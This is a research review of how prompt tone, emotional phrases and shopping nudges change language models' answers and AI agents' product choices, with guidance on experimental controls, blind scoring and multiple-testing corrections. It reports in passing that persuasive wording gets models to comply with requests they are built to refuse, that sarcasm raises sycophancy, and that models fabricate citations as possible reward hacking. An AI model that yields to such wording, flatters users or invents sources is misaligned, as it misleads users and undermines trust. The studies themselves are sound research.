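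In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar retested their own claim. They reported in *Mind Your Tone* (2026) that, on the same 50 questions, the gap between very rude and very polite openings had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4. They also tried 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattering openings and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you".

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
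|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Rudeness no longer helped GPT-4o, but tone had a large effect on two of the other models. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. For Flash Lite, Dobariya and Kumar compared the answers question by question, which is a sounder test, and found that the losses from flattery and threats were clearly significant. Flash Lite's results also show that the small question set was misleading. Very rude openings raised its score by eight points over neutral ones on the original 50 questions but lowered it by four on the 570 questions.

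A threat raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 1.3 points. The effect size was still large (d = 1.6) because the scores hardly varied between runs. The researchers speculate that threats make this model reason more and make GPT-5-nano put its effort into safety checks, but they tested neither idea. Some of GPT-5-nano's drop in accuracy might come from replies with no answer, which are scored as wrong.

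In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) had already tested openings from the 2025 study on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They used 1,446 questions, averaged ten runs of each, and compared tones across questions rather than runs. Rudeness significantly lowered scores in some humanities subjects for the GPT and Llama models. When they pooled the subjects, most differences were no longer significant.

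### Effects that accuracy scores miss

Most of these null results concern average accuracy on questions with a known answer, usually multiple-choice. A phrase can leave that average unchanged and still affect other things users care about. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its average answer grew from 531 to 931 characters, while its accuracy stayed almost exactly the same.

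Prompt wording can greatly change how often a model refuses. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions outside the field of its assigned expert role, it declined to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually citing a lack of expertise. Wharton researchers also found that persuasive wording can make a model much more likely to comply with requests it is designed to refuse.

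Tone may affect how agreeable a model is more than how accurate it is, although the evidence is weak. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added emotional text to prompts for GPT-4o mini, and its accuracy never changed by more than two percentage points. They also had the model compare answers given with and without the emotional text and pick the more positive one. For feedback on mathematics solutions, it picked the answer to the emotional prompt 73% of the time when the added text was encouraging and 27% when it expressed insecurity. These percentages cover only emotional text that GPT-4o mini wrote. The same model also gave the answers and judged them, and the team did no significance tests.

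A study of coding models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6, supports the same conclusion. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) reports that threats lowered correctness scores by 1.5% and made models 52.9% more defensive. Sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0% and raised sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, by 82.5%. The neutral correctness score was 5.88 out of 10, so a 1.5% loss is less than a tenth of a point. The increases in defensiveness and sycophancy are harder to judge without knowing how common these behaviours were to begin with.

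EmotionPrompt may also have improved the quality of longer answers. Li and colleagues had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and the ratings were 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an emotional sentence. Accuracy tests can't refute this result, but it is still uncertain because the team generated only one answer to each question with each kind of prompt, and having more raters can't make up for so few answers.

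A phrase can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, which limits how far it can raise an exam score. The same phrase might have a much larger effect on a choice between two similar hotels, because that choice depends less on knowledge and has no correct answer.

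## Do nudges steer AI agents that shop and choose?

An agent that shops for someone often has to choose between similar products, with no correct answer. Small cues can change such choices far more than emotional phrases change exam scores. In several experiments, agents kept a preselected product or chose one with a favourable label more than nine times out of ten. The same nudges affect people much less. But the effects on agents are largest when the products are otherwise about equal, and they usually shrink when one has a better rating or a lower price.

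### Defaults, suggestions and cheap information

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets, each containing up to ten of each kind of prize. The player can see how many points each kind is worth, but not how many of each kind a basket contains. The player loses two points for each of these numbers they uncover, so a good player uncovers only a few before choosing.

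In one version, half the rounds began with a default, the basket with the most prizes in total, which players could accept or decline. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without the default and 88% with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time when it was the default. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, close to the human rate.

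Accepting the offer was a good strategy, though the researchers call the models' response to it hypersensitivity. The game truthfully told players that this basket would earn the most if all prizes were equally valuable. Choosing at random earns 150 points a round on average, and perfect play earns 184. With the offer, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 143 points to 180, while the average for people, who accepted more selectively, rose from 161 to 175. Four models averaged exactly 179.54 points, which suggests that all four accepted every time.

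Suggestions are better evidence of a weakness. In another version, the game pointed to a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number, with a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" When this message came at the start, people chose the suggested basket 37% of the time, while the models chose it 62% to 99% of the time. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172, but GPT-4o earned at most 159. The models varied more when the suggestion came after they had chosen a basket. People then switched to the suggested basket 34% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only about 14% of the time.

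The third cue reduced the points deducted for uncovering numbers for one kind of prize from three to one. This is not strictly a nudge, because it changes how many points the player loses. Only three of the eight models were more likely than people to start with those numbers. But people were less likely to start with them when that prize was not the most valuable, and the prize's value affected the models' choices much less.

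The models were still sensitive to nudges when asked to reason step by step or shown examples of games played by people.

### Short texts on product pages

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents in a more realistic setting, an imitation online shop. Each agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers' software added one of ten short texts, such as "This product is a best seller!", to one of the pages. The 50 product pairs came from a real catalogue, and the products in each pair shared a category, with prices within 50% of each other and customer ratings within ten points on a 100-point scale. The team tested 17 models, and 30 people chose from the same pairs.

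The researchers measured how much more often agents chose the product the text favoured than the other one. A gap of 40 percentage points, for example, means agents chose the favoured product 70% of the time and the other 30%. The gap was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but only 1 point for Llama 4 Maverick. It was also close to zero for GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always chose the product it had viewed first.

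The nudge effect was 10 points for people and averaged 15 points across the 17 models. A minority of very responsive models account for most of that average. Nine of the models had a smaller nudge effect than people did, although the paper states that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension measured.

The wording of the text also mattered. The claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick had the largest average effect, and the most responsive models followed it almost every time. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, but it is an offer rather than a nudge, because it changes what the customer gets for the money. Two more of the ten texts, free shipping and a ban on returns, also change the terms of the purchase. The average effects therefore include some responses to real advantages.

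### A preselected product and a satisfaction label

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested newer models in a simulated grocery shop with two products in each of six categories, such as bread and pasta. Agents used the shop through a web browser and were told to learn about the products and select the one they preferred in each category. One version opened with a product in each category already selected. Another labelled one product in each category as having the highest customer satisfaction. A third had neither nudge.

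The team ran 3,600 agents on six models, for a total of 21,600 choices. Half the agents had reasoning switched off, and half had it set to high. The team also varied which product in each pair received the nudge, so agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time if the nudge had no effect. Without reasoning, agents kept the preselected product an estimated 92% of the time and chose the labelled product 96% of the time. With high reasoning, they kept the preselected product 86% of the time and chose the labelled one 98% of the time.

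| Model | Kept the default: no reasoning / high reasoning | Followed the label: no reasoning / high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% / 73% | 99.7% / 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% / 88% | 91% / 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% / 48% | 98% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% / 88% | 83% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 99% | 97% / nearly 100% |

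The average effect of reasoning hides large differences between models. Reasoning removed the default's effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which then chose the default at about the rate expected by chance, but it hardly changed the effect in three of the other models. Reasoning clearly strengthened the label's effect only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Several models already followed the label so consistently without reasoning that reasoning could not increase its effect much.

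Halimeh and colleagues explain the results with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. On this account, a default works without deliberation, but people have to process a label's content for it to affect them. A simpler explanation fits the data equally well. An agent that compares two products may find a reason to change the preselected one, and any satisfaction label is one of the facts it compares. Under either explanation, more reasoning does not generally protect an agent from nudges.

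### People in the same shop

The grocery shop came from an experiment on German consumers in *Who can be nudged?* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2021). Participants imagined buying the missing ingredients for a dinner with friends. The experiment was run twice, with 519 and then 1,042 participants. Some saw a preselected product, some saw a label for the highest customer recommendation rate, and some saw both on the same product. The percentages for people in the next table were calculated from the log-odds in the paper.

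| Nudge | People, first experiment | People, second experiment | Agents without reasoning | Agents with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 62% | 61% | 92% | 86% |
| Label | 58% | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Both | 71% | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |

A single nudge's effect on people corresponds to a d of about 0.2 to 0.3. Converted the same way, the average effect on agents is about 1.2 for the default and 2.0 for the label. The default made people about 1.6 times as likely to choose a product as to reject it. For agents, the default multiplied the odds of choosing the product by almost nine, and the label multiplied them by 37.

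Part of this difference may come from people's tastes. Ingendahl and colleagues had checked in advance that shoppers overall liked the two products in each pair about equally, but most individual shoppers could still have clearly preferred one of them. A label probably won't persuade someone who dislikes rye bread to choose it. The agents had no information about the customer's tastes, so there was less to outweigh the label. The label also differed slightly between the two studies, and the people knew they would not receive the groceries.

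Thinking harder did not change how the nudges affected people. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that they would have to write a justification of their choices for experts to rate. These participants spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, compared with 148 for the others, but followed the nudges just as often. An extra half-minute is a much weaker change than switching on a model's reasoning, so this is only limited evidence that thinking harder affects people and models differently.

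### Models that choose without writing

Decision models are a newer kind of AI model that picks from a list of options without generating text. They assign each option a probability, which makes them faster and cheaper than language models. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran three decision models through the grocery shop 600 times each, 200 times per version of the shop.

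| Decision model | Developer | Kept the default | Followed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe AI | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | Microsoft | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | Liquid AI | 99.4% | 96% |

Without a nudge, the three decision models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. All three responded more strongly to the default than to the label, whereas language models with high reasoning responded more strongly to the label. Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as support for dual-process theory, since decision models choose without reasoning first. But with reasoning off, the language models also followed the label more often than the default (96% of the time against 92%), so lack of reasoning alone doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also changed the task instructions and browser software slightly, and have not yet compared the two kinds of model under identical conditions.

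The way the agent chose may have exaggerated the effects. It always took the action with the highest probability, as a language model does at temperature zero, so even a slight influence could change every choice. The default almost always decided the choice, as the 99.9% rate shows, but its influence each time may have been weak.

### Is the label just breaking a tie?

Following a label can be sensible when two products are otherwise equal, because the label is the only information that separates them. Keeping a default saves a step, and the customer loses nothing either way. An agent that follows the label 98% of the time when two loaves of bread are otherwise equal might ignore it when the other loaf costs half as much.

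The agents in the grocery shop may have had preferences even though they chose the target 50% of the time without a nudge. A model that always chose the same loaf would also score 50%, because each loaf was the target half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time, whichever product that was, so any preferences it had must have been weaker than the effect of the label.

Cherep and colleagues tested the objection more directly in their imitation shop. They repeated the experiment with new pairs of equally rated products, and then changed the prices so that the two products in each pair also cost the same. The next table compares the effects of the added texts with those of a higher rating and a lower price. All figures are gaps in percentage points, and the last row averages the published results for all 17 models.

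| Model | Higher rating, original pairs | Lower price, original pairs | Added text, original pairs | Added text, same rating | Added text, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 31 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Average of 17 models | 48 | 22 | 15 | 20 | 32 |

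The results for o3 fit the tie-breaking explanation well. The added text had little effect when the products differed in rating and price, but a large effect when they matched on both. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same pairs of products. Making the prices equal raised the effect of the text from 19 points to 48 for o3, and from 22 to 53 for GPT-5.

Tie-breaking explains much less of the effect on Claude Sonnet 4. In the original pairs, an added text still produced a gap of 37 points, slightly more than a lower price did. But a higher rating had a larger effect than an added text in all 17 models, even though the ratings in a pair never differed by more than ten points. A small test with three products instead of two gave a similar result. Across six models, the texts had an effect of 5 to 25 points, while having the highest rating had an effect of 74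 to 98 points.

These averages do not show how large a real difference has to be to outweigh a label's effect. In a separate test, Cherep and colleagues found that agents responded to which product was cheaper but much less to how much cheaper it was. Even a doubled price had only a modest effect. If that holds generally, an agent that ignores a label when the other product is slightly cheaper won't necessarily do much better when the difference is large. But these were real products that also differed in other ways, and an agent might reasonably take a much higher price as a sign of better quality.

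### How much extra will an agent pay for a label?

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price difference a label can offset. They showed models two products with the same rating, specifications and price, and added a one-sentence label to one. They then raised the labeled product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other, to find the price at which models chose it only half the time. Their main results cover seven models and more than 113,000 choices between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines.

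For six of the cues, models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase that cancelled the cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A cue can therefore decide nearly every choice between equal products whether its influence is very small or quite large. This means we can't tell from the near-total rates in the grocery shop how strong the influence was there.

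It can be reasonable for an agent to pay slightly more for a labelled product. If 10,000 customers really have chosen a pair of headphones, that is some evidence of quality. But sellers can write such claims without any basis, so whether an agent can reasonably trust one depends on who wrote it and whether anyone checked it.

The clearest evidence of a bias comes from two sentences that stated the same fact. One product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the other had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The first sentence gives no reason to pay more, yet canceling its advantage took one of the largest price increases in the study. Tie-breaking cannot explain a preference that persists when the product is more expensive. At equal prices, models chose the product with the "keep it" sentence less often than a product described as nearly out of stock, so choice rates alone would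 have understated the sentence's influence.

The study has its own limits. The models had to answer with a single word, which left no room for visible reasoning, and most of them were older than those in the grocery shop. The researchers also tested Jev, one of the three decision models. It resisted most of the cues but responded to the strongest claims about sales.

Evidence about defaults is weaker when the choice matters. The products in the grocery shop were about equally good, and the default in the basket game was usually a good choice. None of these experiments tested how often agents keep a clearly worse preselected product, such as a more expensive subscription with no extra benefits.

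### Choices with more products and clearer instructions

Agents also make mistakes when one product is clearly better, which makes it harder to see them as careful shoppers who use labels only to break ties. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) showed agents a page with eight products. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated product 29% of the time. Larger differences in rating greatly reduced such mistakes.

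In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags. Agents were more likely to choose a product with a tag that endorsed it, and less likely to choose one tagged as "sponsored", a label that sellers pay for. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. So tags and positions still affect agents' choices when products differ in several ways.

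In most of these experiments, the agent was told almost nothing about the customer, and a single sentence about the customer's preferences can change the result. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the customer did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added texts almost disappeared. When told that the customer valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed the texts nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and rating.

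But instructions work better against some cues than others. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position on the page, position still had a substantial effect. A customer may be able to stop an agent from relying on expert endorsements by telling it not to, but the same approach may not work for the order of search results.

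## How can one tell that the named cue caused the change?

When an agent buys the product labelled "best seller", it may be responding to the claim about sales or to the extra line of text on one of the two pages. A cue may also change the format or repeat a word from one of the options. Comparing answers with and without the cue measures the combined effect of all these changes. To show that the cue's meaning caused the difference, researchers also need prompts that make the same incidental changes without that meaning.

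Incidental changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the whole prompt twice. When the models were told not to reason, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. When asked for the 25th name in a list, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% correct to 97%. A cue that happens to restate part of the question might therefore help through repetition alone.

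### Six control conditions

Most of the examples below use the EmotionPrompt sentence "This is very important to my career".

| Control | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | "The library is open until six today" | Whether any extra sentence has the same effect |
| Same words, scrambled | "Career to very my this important is" | Whether the words work without forming a sentence |
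| Opposite meaning | "This is completely unimportant to my career" | Whether the effect depends on the meaning |
| Removal | Rewrite a prompt that mentions the career so that it no longer does, and compare it with a rewrite that still does | Whether the effect disappears with the cue or with any rewording |
| Increasing doses | The sentence once, twice and four times, with neutral sentences keeping the total length the same | Whether more of the cue has more effect |
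| Swapping | Move the "best seller" label to the other product | Whether the choice follows the label or the product |

Neutral text is the simplest control, but it can have effects of its own. When Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with full stops to match the length of the repeated prompts, accuracy did not improve, so length did not explain their result. But Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that meaningless filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on maths problems from 45% to about 51% when it had to answer immediately. Counting to 300 and 300 words of dummy Latin worked equally well. On arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%. If neutral text does that much harm, a useless cue of the same length could look helpful by comparison, so researchers should also report results with no added text.

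The control text should also go in the same place as the cue. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler improved answers only when it came between the question and the answer, not before the question.

A comparison is more informative with several control texts. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models describe themselves, then tested how reading a description changed their choices on 110 questions. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a model tested twice matched itself at 0.979, and this fell to 0.918 after it read its own description. But a text about ocean currents lowered the figure to 0.954, and one about everyday scenes lowered it to 0.943, so irrelevant prose produced roughly half the drop. Another model's description lowered it to 0.926, so little of the effect depends on the description being the model's own.

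Scrambling a sentence's words keeps its vocabulary and length. If the scrambled sentence works as well as the original, the model is probably responding to individual words. If it works less well, the result is harder to interpret, because garbled text may itself disrupt the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on one model and found that the benefit depended on the kind. The order of the filler also mattered, even though the filler had no relevant meaning.

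A cue with the opposite meaning is often the best test, since it can match the original in length, position and most of its words. In Ong's experiment with pictures, Pixtral-12B defected more often after both kind and selfish pictures, so selfishness cannot explain most of that change. Even when meaning matters, the model may draw an inference the researchers did not intend. In an example from Lin (2026), *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, a product's price rises from $5 to $8, and the model may assume that competitors' prices have risen too unless the prompt rules this out.

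Removing a cue usually means rewriting the text around it, which may have an effect of its own. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, therefore compared passages rewritten to remove the cues against passages that were merely reworded. The researchers also checked that the two passages in each pair stayed similar in length, and dropped the 25 of 250 rewrites that failed their checks.

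Dose patterns are easy to misread. Opus 4.5 scored 45%, 49%, 51%, 51% and 52% when given one, two, three, five and ten copies of a maths problem. Someone who tested only three, five and ten copies would have seen almost no pattern and might have concluded that repetition does nothing. Repeated assertions behave similarly. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that they may change a model's answer, fail to change it, or reach a point where more repetition adds nothing.

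Moving the cue between options separates its effect from that of the option carrying it, which is why the shopping studies varied which product had the label. Babu and colleagues initially lacked this control. They gave models examples of another model's choices in which the chosen option always came first. The models then picked the first option on 63% of new questions, up from 50%, which made the examples look harmful. When the researchers randomised the order, the figure fell to 51%. After they also replaced unreliable example questions, the apparent harm almost disappeared.

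Some claims do not depend on what the cue means. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) pairs cues with unrelated decisions, for example the position of typos in a story with a choice between the numbers 5 and 7. The natural control for one set of typos is another set in different places.

### A worked case: why Gemma 4 favoured the first document

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) combined several of these controls in a study of Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. Each prompt contained two short passages that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Gemma tended to choose the word in the first passage. The model might simply have been copying the first pattern it read, because the passages contained short phrases such as "is Agile" and "is Waterfall".

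Fitch tested each pair of words in four versions, swapping the order of the passages and which source recommended which word. Each word therefore came first in two versions and second in the other two. Comparing these two sets of versions isolates the effect of position, because any tendency Gemma has to choose the word "Waterfall" is present in both and cancels out. In a pilot without the full set of swaps, such tendencies produced an artificial swing of nearly five to one in the odds.

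The last column of the table gives the odds of choosing a word when its passage came first, divided by the odds when it came second. A value of 1 would mean that order had no effect. The figures are converted from the log-odds in the paper.

| Source labels | Wording of the passages | Copies of the short phrase | Advantage of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical except for the answer | 2 | 2.6 |
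| Neutral | Identical except for the answer | 0 | 5.9 |
| Neutral | Different | 1 | 2.1 |
| Neutral | Different | 0 | 3.6 |
| Official guideline and team update | Identical except for the answer | 2 | 3.9 |
| Official guideline and team update | Identical except for the answer | 0 | 3.1 |
| Official guideline and team update | Different | 1 | 1.4 |
| Official guideline and team update | Different | 0 | 2.6 |

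If copying the phrase caused the preference, removing the phrase should have weakened it. Removing it instead made the advantage of coming first about 2.2 times as large (95% interval 1.6 to 3.2) with neutral labels, and made no clear difference with the guideline and update labels, with identical wording in both cases. This is good evidence against the copying explanation, but it does not show that removing the phrase itself strengthened the preference, because Fitch removed it by rewriting sentences. In one template, "the required configuration is Agile" became "Agile is the required configuration", which also moved the answer to the front. No condition reworded the sentences in a similar way but kept the phrase.

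The advantage also did not change consistently with the number of phrases. With neutral labels, it was 2.6 with two phrases, 2.1 with one and 3.6 with none. Fitch considers this enough on its own to refute the copying explanation, but going from two phrases to one also changed the passages from identical to different wording. This problem is acknowledged in an appendix to the paper.

Word-for-word repetition between the passages mattered more. With neutral labels and no short phrase, the advantage of coming first was 5.9 when the passages were identical except for the answer and 3.6 when their wording differed. With the guideline and update labels, the gap was much smaller (3.1 against 2.6). Even this finding is uncertain, because Fitch averaged the results from both orders of the differently worded passages, while identical passages have only one arrangement. Fitch accepts that the design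 cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of this averaging.

The study used only 13 pairs of words, all project-management terms, and ran the model 784 times. The main concern is whether other words, questions and models would give the same result. The small number of runs matters less because there was no random sampling. Fitch had dropped a 14th pair that failed a check, and including it did not change the main findings.

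Fitch also found that the source of a recommendation could matter more than its position. In the cleanest test, presenting a word as a recent team update rather than an official guideline multiplied the odds that Gemma would choose it by about eight, while putting it first multiplied them by 1.7. But the label and the wording of the passage changed together, so either may have caused the effect. The test also compared the two sources only with each other, so the update may have raised the odds or the guideline may have lowered them.

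### Scoring answers without knowing the condition

Even with a well-controlled prompt, the result can be wrong if the condition affects the scoring. In Brussels, experimenters who expected people to walk faster recorded faster walking with their stopwatches, though the sensors showed no real difference. Someone rating a model's answers for warmth could make the same mistake after seeing that the user had been kind. An AI grader is also a language model, so a cue left in the text it reads could change its ratings directly.

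Blind scoring prevents most of the bias that arises when graders know which condition an answer came from. Researchers separate the answers from the prompts, give the answers random codes, mix the conditions together, and look up the codes only after scoring everything. Some answers still reveal the condition, for example by wishing the user luck with their career. Researchers can remove such remarks by a fixed rule, or ask the graders to guess the condition and check whether they do better than chance.

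Blind graders can still make more errors in one condition than in another. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked language models 900 questions about law, medicine and science and checked whether the works they cited existed. One prompt asked for at least two citations. Longer answers have more room for false citations, so a control prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. The table shows how often models trained to follow instructions gave at least one fabricated citation.

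| Prompt | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 32% | 34% |
| Longer answer | 45% | 45% |
| At least two citations | 57% | 74% |

The original scoring accepted every citation that a database search had marked as real. Some were wrongly marked, and these were more common in answers to the request for citations. Correcting the errors more than doubled the gap between the last two prompts, from 13 points to 28. Both figures are well above the five-point threshold that Naboulsi had set in advance, so the request for citations mattered under either scoring. A person who did not know the conditions labelled a sample by hand. The database search alone agreed with only 46% of those labels, so Naboulsi added an AI judge that could search the web.

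The way fabrication was counted also enlarged the effect. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained even one false citation, and models gave more citations per answer when asked for them. If 40% of all citations were false, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated 40% of the time, and an answer with two would count as fabricated 64% of the time. Naboulsi found that part of the effect came from models citing more.

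Researchers also need a fixed parsing rule for turning written replies into scores. Babu and colleagues took the first standalone "A" or "B" in each reply as the answer, so "I cannot select A or B" counted as a choice of A. Only 163 of 96,504 scored replies in the main part of the study contained both letters, and stricter rules barely changed the main results. In a study with more refusals, the rule could determine the outcome. If researchers keep the complete replies, as Lin recommends, others can rescore them with a different rule.

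Leaving out refusals can create an apparent effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" 50 times and "no" 50 times without a cue, and with the cue, 20 of the "no" answers become refusals. The share of "yes" among the remaining 80 answers rises from 50% to 62.5%, although the number of "yes" answers has not changed. Researchers should decide before the experiment whether to count refusals as a separate outcome, as failures or as missing data, and then check whether another choice changes the conclusion. Naboulsi decided in advance to count an answer with no citations as not fabricated. Naboulsi left out answers that cited only sources nobody could verify, and counting them as fabricated instead did not change the conclusions.

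### When does an outcome deserve a psychological name?

Even carefully scored answers may not measure what researchers say they measure. Lin cites research in which models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts, which makes it doubtful that the questionnaire measured extroversion. If a cue shifted those answers, that would not show that it had changed the models' personality.

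Lin wants evidence that scores stay similar across repeated runs and different wordings of the same question before giving an outcome a psychological name. Answers to questions meant to measure the same trait should be consistent, and the scores should correlate with similar measures but not with unrelated ones. The scores should also predict behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model that scores high on a neuroticism scale should use more negative emotional words when it writes freely.

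Lin recommends naming the outcome after the behaviour by default. Researchers who use a term such as "conscientiousness-analogous" need to argue for the comparison, and those who use the plain human term need evidence that the test measures the same thing in people and models. In Lin's worked example, a researcher has a model read a story about individualism or collectivism and then measures its "selfhood" with multiple-choice questions about ambiguous requests. The researcher fixes the scoring key in advance and calls the outcome "self-referential response consistency". If the story changes the scores, the researcher can conclude that it changed how the model answers such questions, but not that it changed the model's sense of self.

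Researchers can make a narrower claim without much of this evidence. They can report the share of agents that buy a labelled product without attributing it to a psychological trait, and a seller or regulator may care about that share whatever its cause. But if researchers call the agents "trusting", they should show that the agents also rely on other people's claims in tasks that don't involve shopping.

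## What happens when many cues are tried and the best is reported?

A phrase can pass every control condition by luck if it was the best of forty tried. Cue search means trying many cues or wordings and keeping those that work best. It takes little effort with a language model and is often a sensible way to improve a prompt. But some cue will score best even if none of them work, and the best cue's score from the search usually exaggerates its effect.

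### How often useless cues succeed, and by how much

If a researcher tests a cue that does nothing and counts p < 0.05 as a success, the chance of a false positive is 5%. With m independent useless cues, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 64% for 20 cues and 99.4% for 100. Half of these false positives make the cue seem harmful, so a researcher who counts only apparent improvements has a 2.5% chance of a false positive per cue. The chance of at least one is then 40% for 20 cues and 92% for 100.

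Picking the best of many useless phrases can also produce a sizeable false effect. Suppose researchers test 40 useless phrases on a task that a model gets right half the time. For each phrase, they collect 200 answers with the phrase and a separate control group of 200 answers without it. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5 points. The 40 observed effects therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 40 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the centre, so the best phrase will appear to raise the score by about 10.8 points on average.

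A study could use fewer answers by comparing all 40 phrases with one control group of 200 answers. Chance variation in the control score then shifts all 40 measured effects by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. Only the 3.5 points of noise in the phrases' own scores affects the ranking, and the best phrase appears to help by about 7.6 points on average. In any one study, though, an unusually low control score can make most of the phrases look helpful.

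| Useless cues tested | Chance of at least one false success | Average apparent gain of the best, own control groups | Average apparent gain of the best, shared control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 5.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 64% | 9.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 40 | 87% | 10.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 12.5 points | 8.9 points |

The percentages assume that each cue has its own control group, because sharing one would make the tests depend on each other. Collecting four times as many answers per group would halve the apparent gains but leave the percentages unchanged.

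Usually some cues really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this case, assuming that true effects and chance errors both follow bell curves. Let s be the standard deviation of the cues' true effects and e the standard deviation of the chance error in each cue's score. On average, the top-scoring cue of 40 will appear to beat the average cue by 2.16 × √(s² + e²), but only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. If s and e are both 3.5 points, the top-scoring cue appears to lead by 10.7 points and really leads by 5.3.

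### Stricter thresholds

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 phrases a result needs p < 0.00125. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, and 40 × 0.00125 is 5%. This is true even if the tests are not independent, so the correction also works when the phrases share a control group. In the example, a phrase would have to appear to help by about 16 points to pass.

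The correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including those abandoned early. It also reduces statistical power. A phrase that really adds 10 points would pass the 16-point threshold only 11% of the time, compared with 52% for the usual 9.8-point threshold. Raising the power to 80% takes about 830 answers per group, or about 390 without the correction. The extra answers are a serious expense with human participants but often a minor one with a model.

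Hu and Tang use a refinement called the Holm correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.

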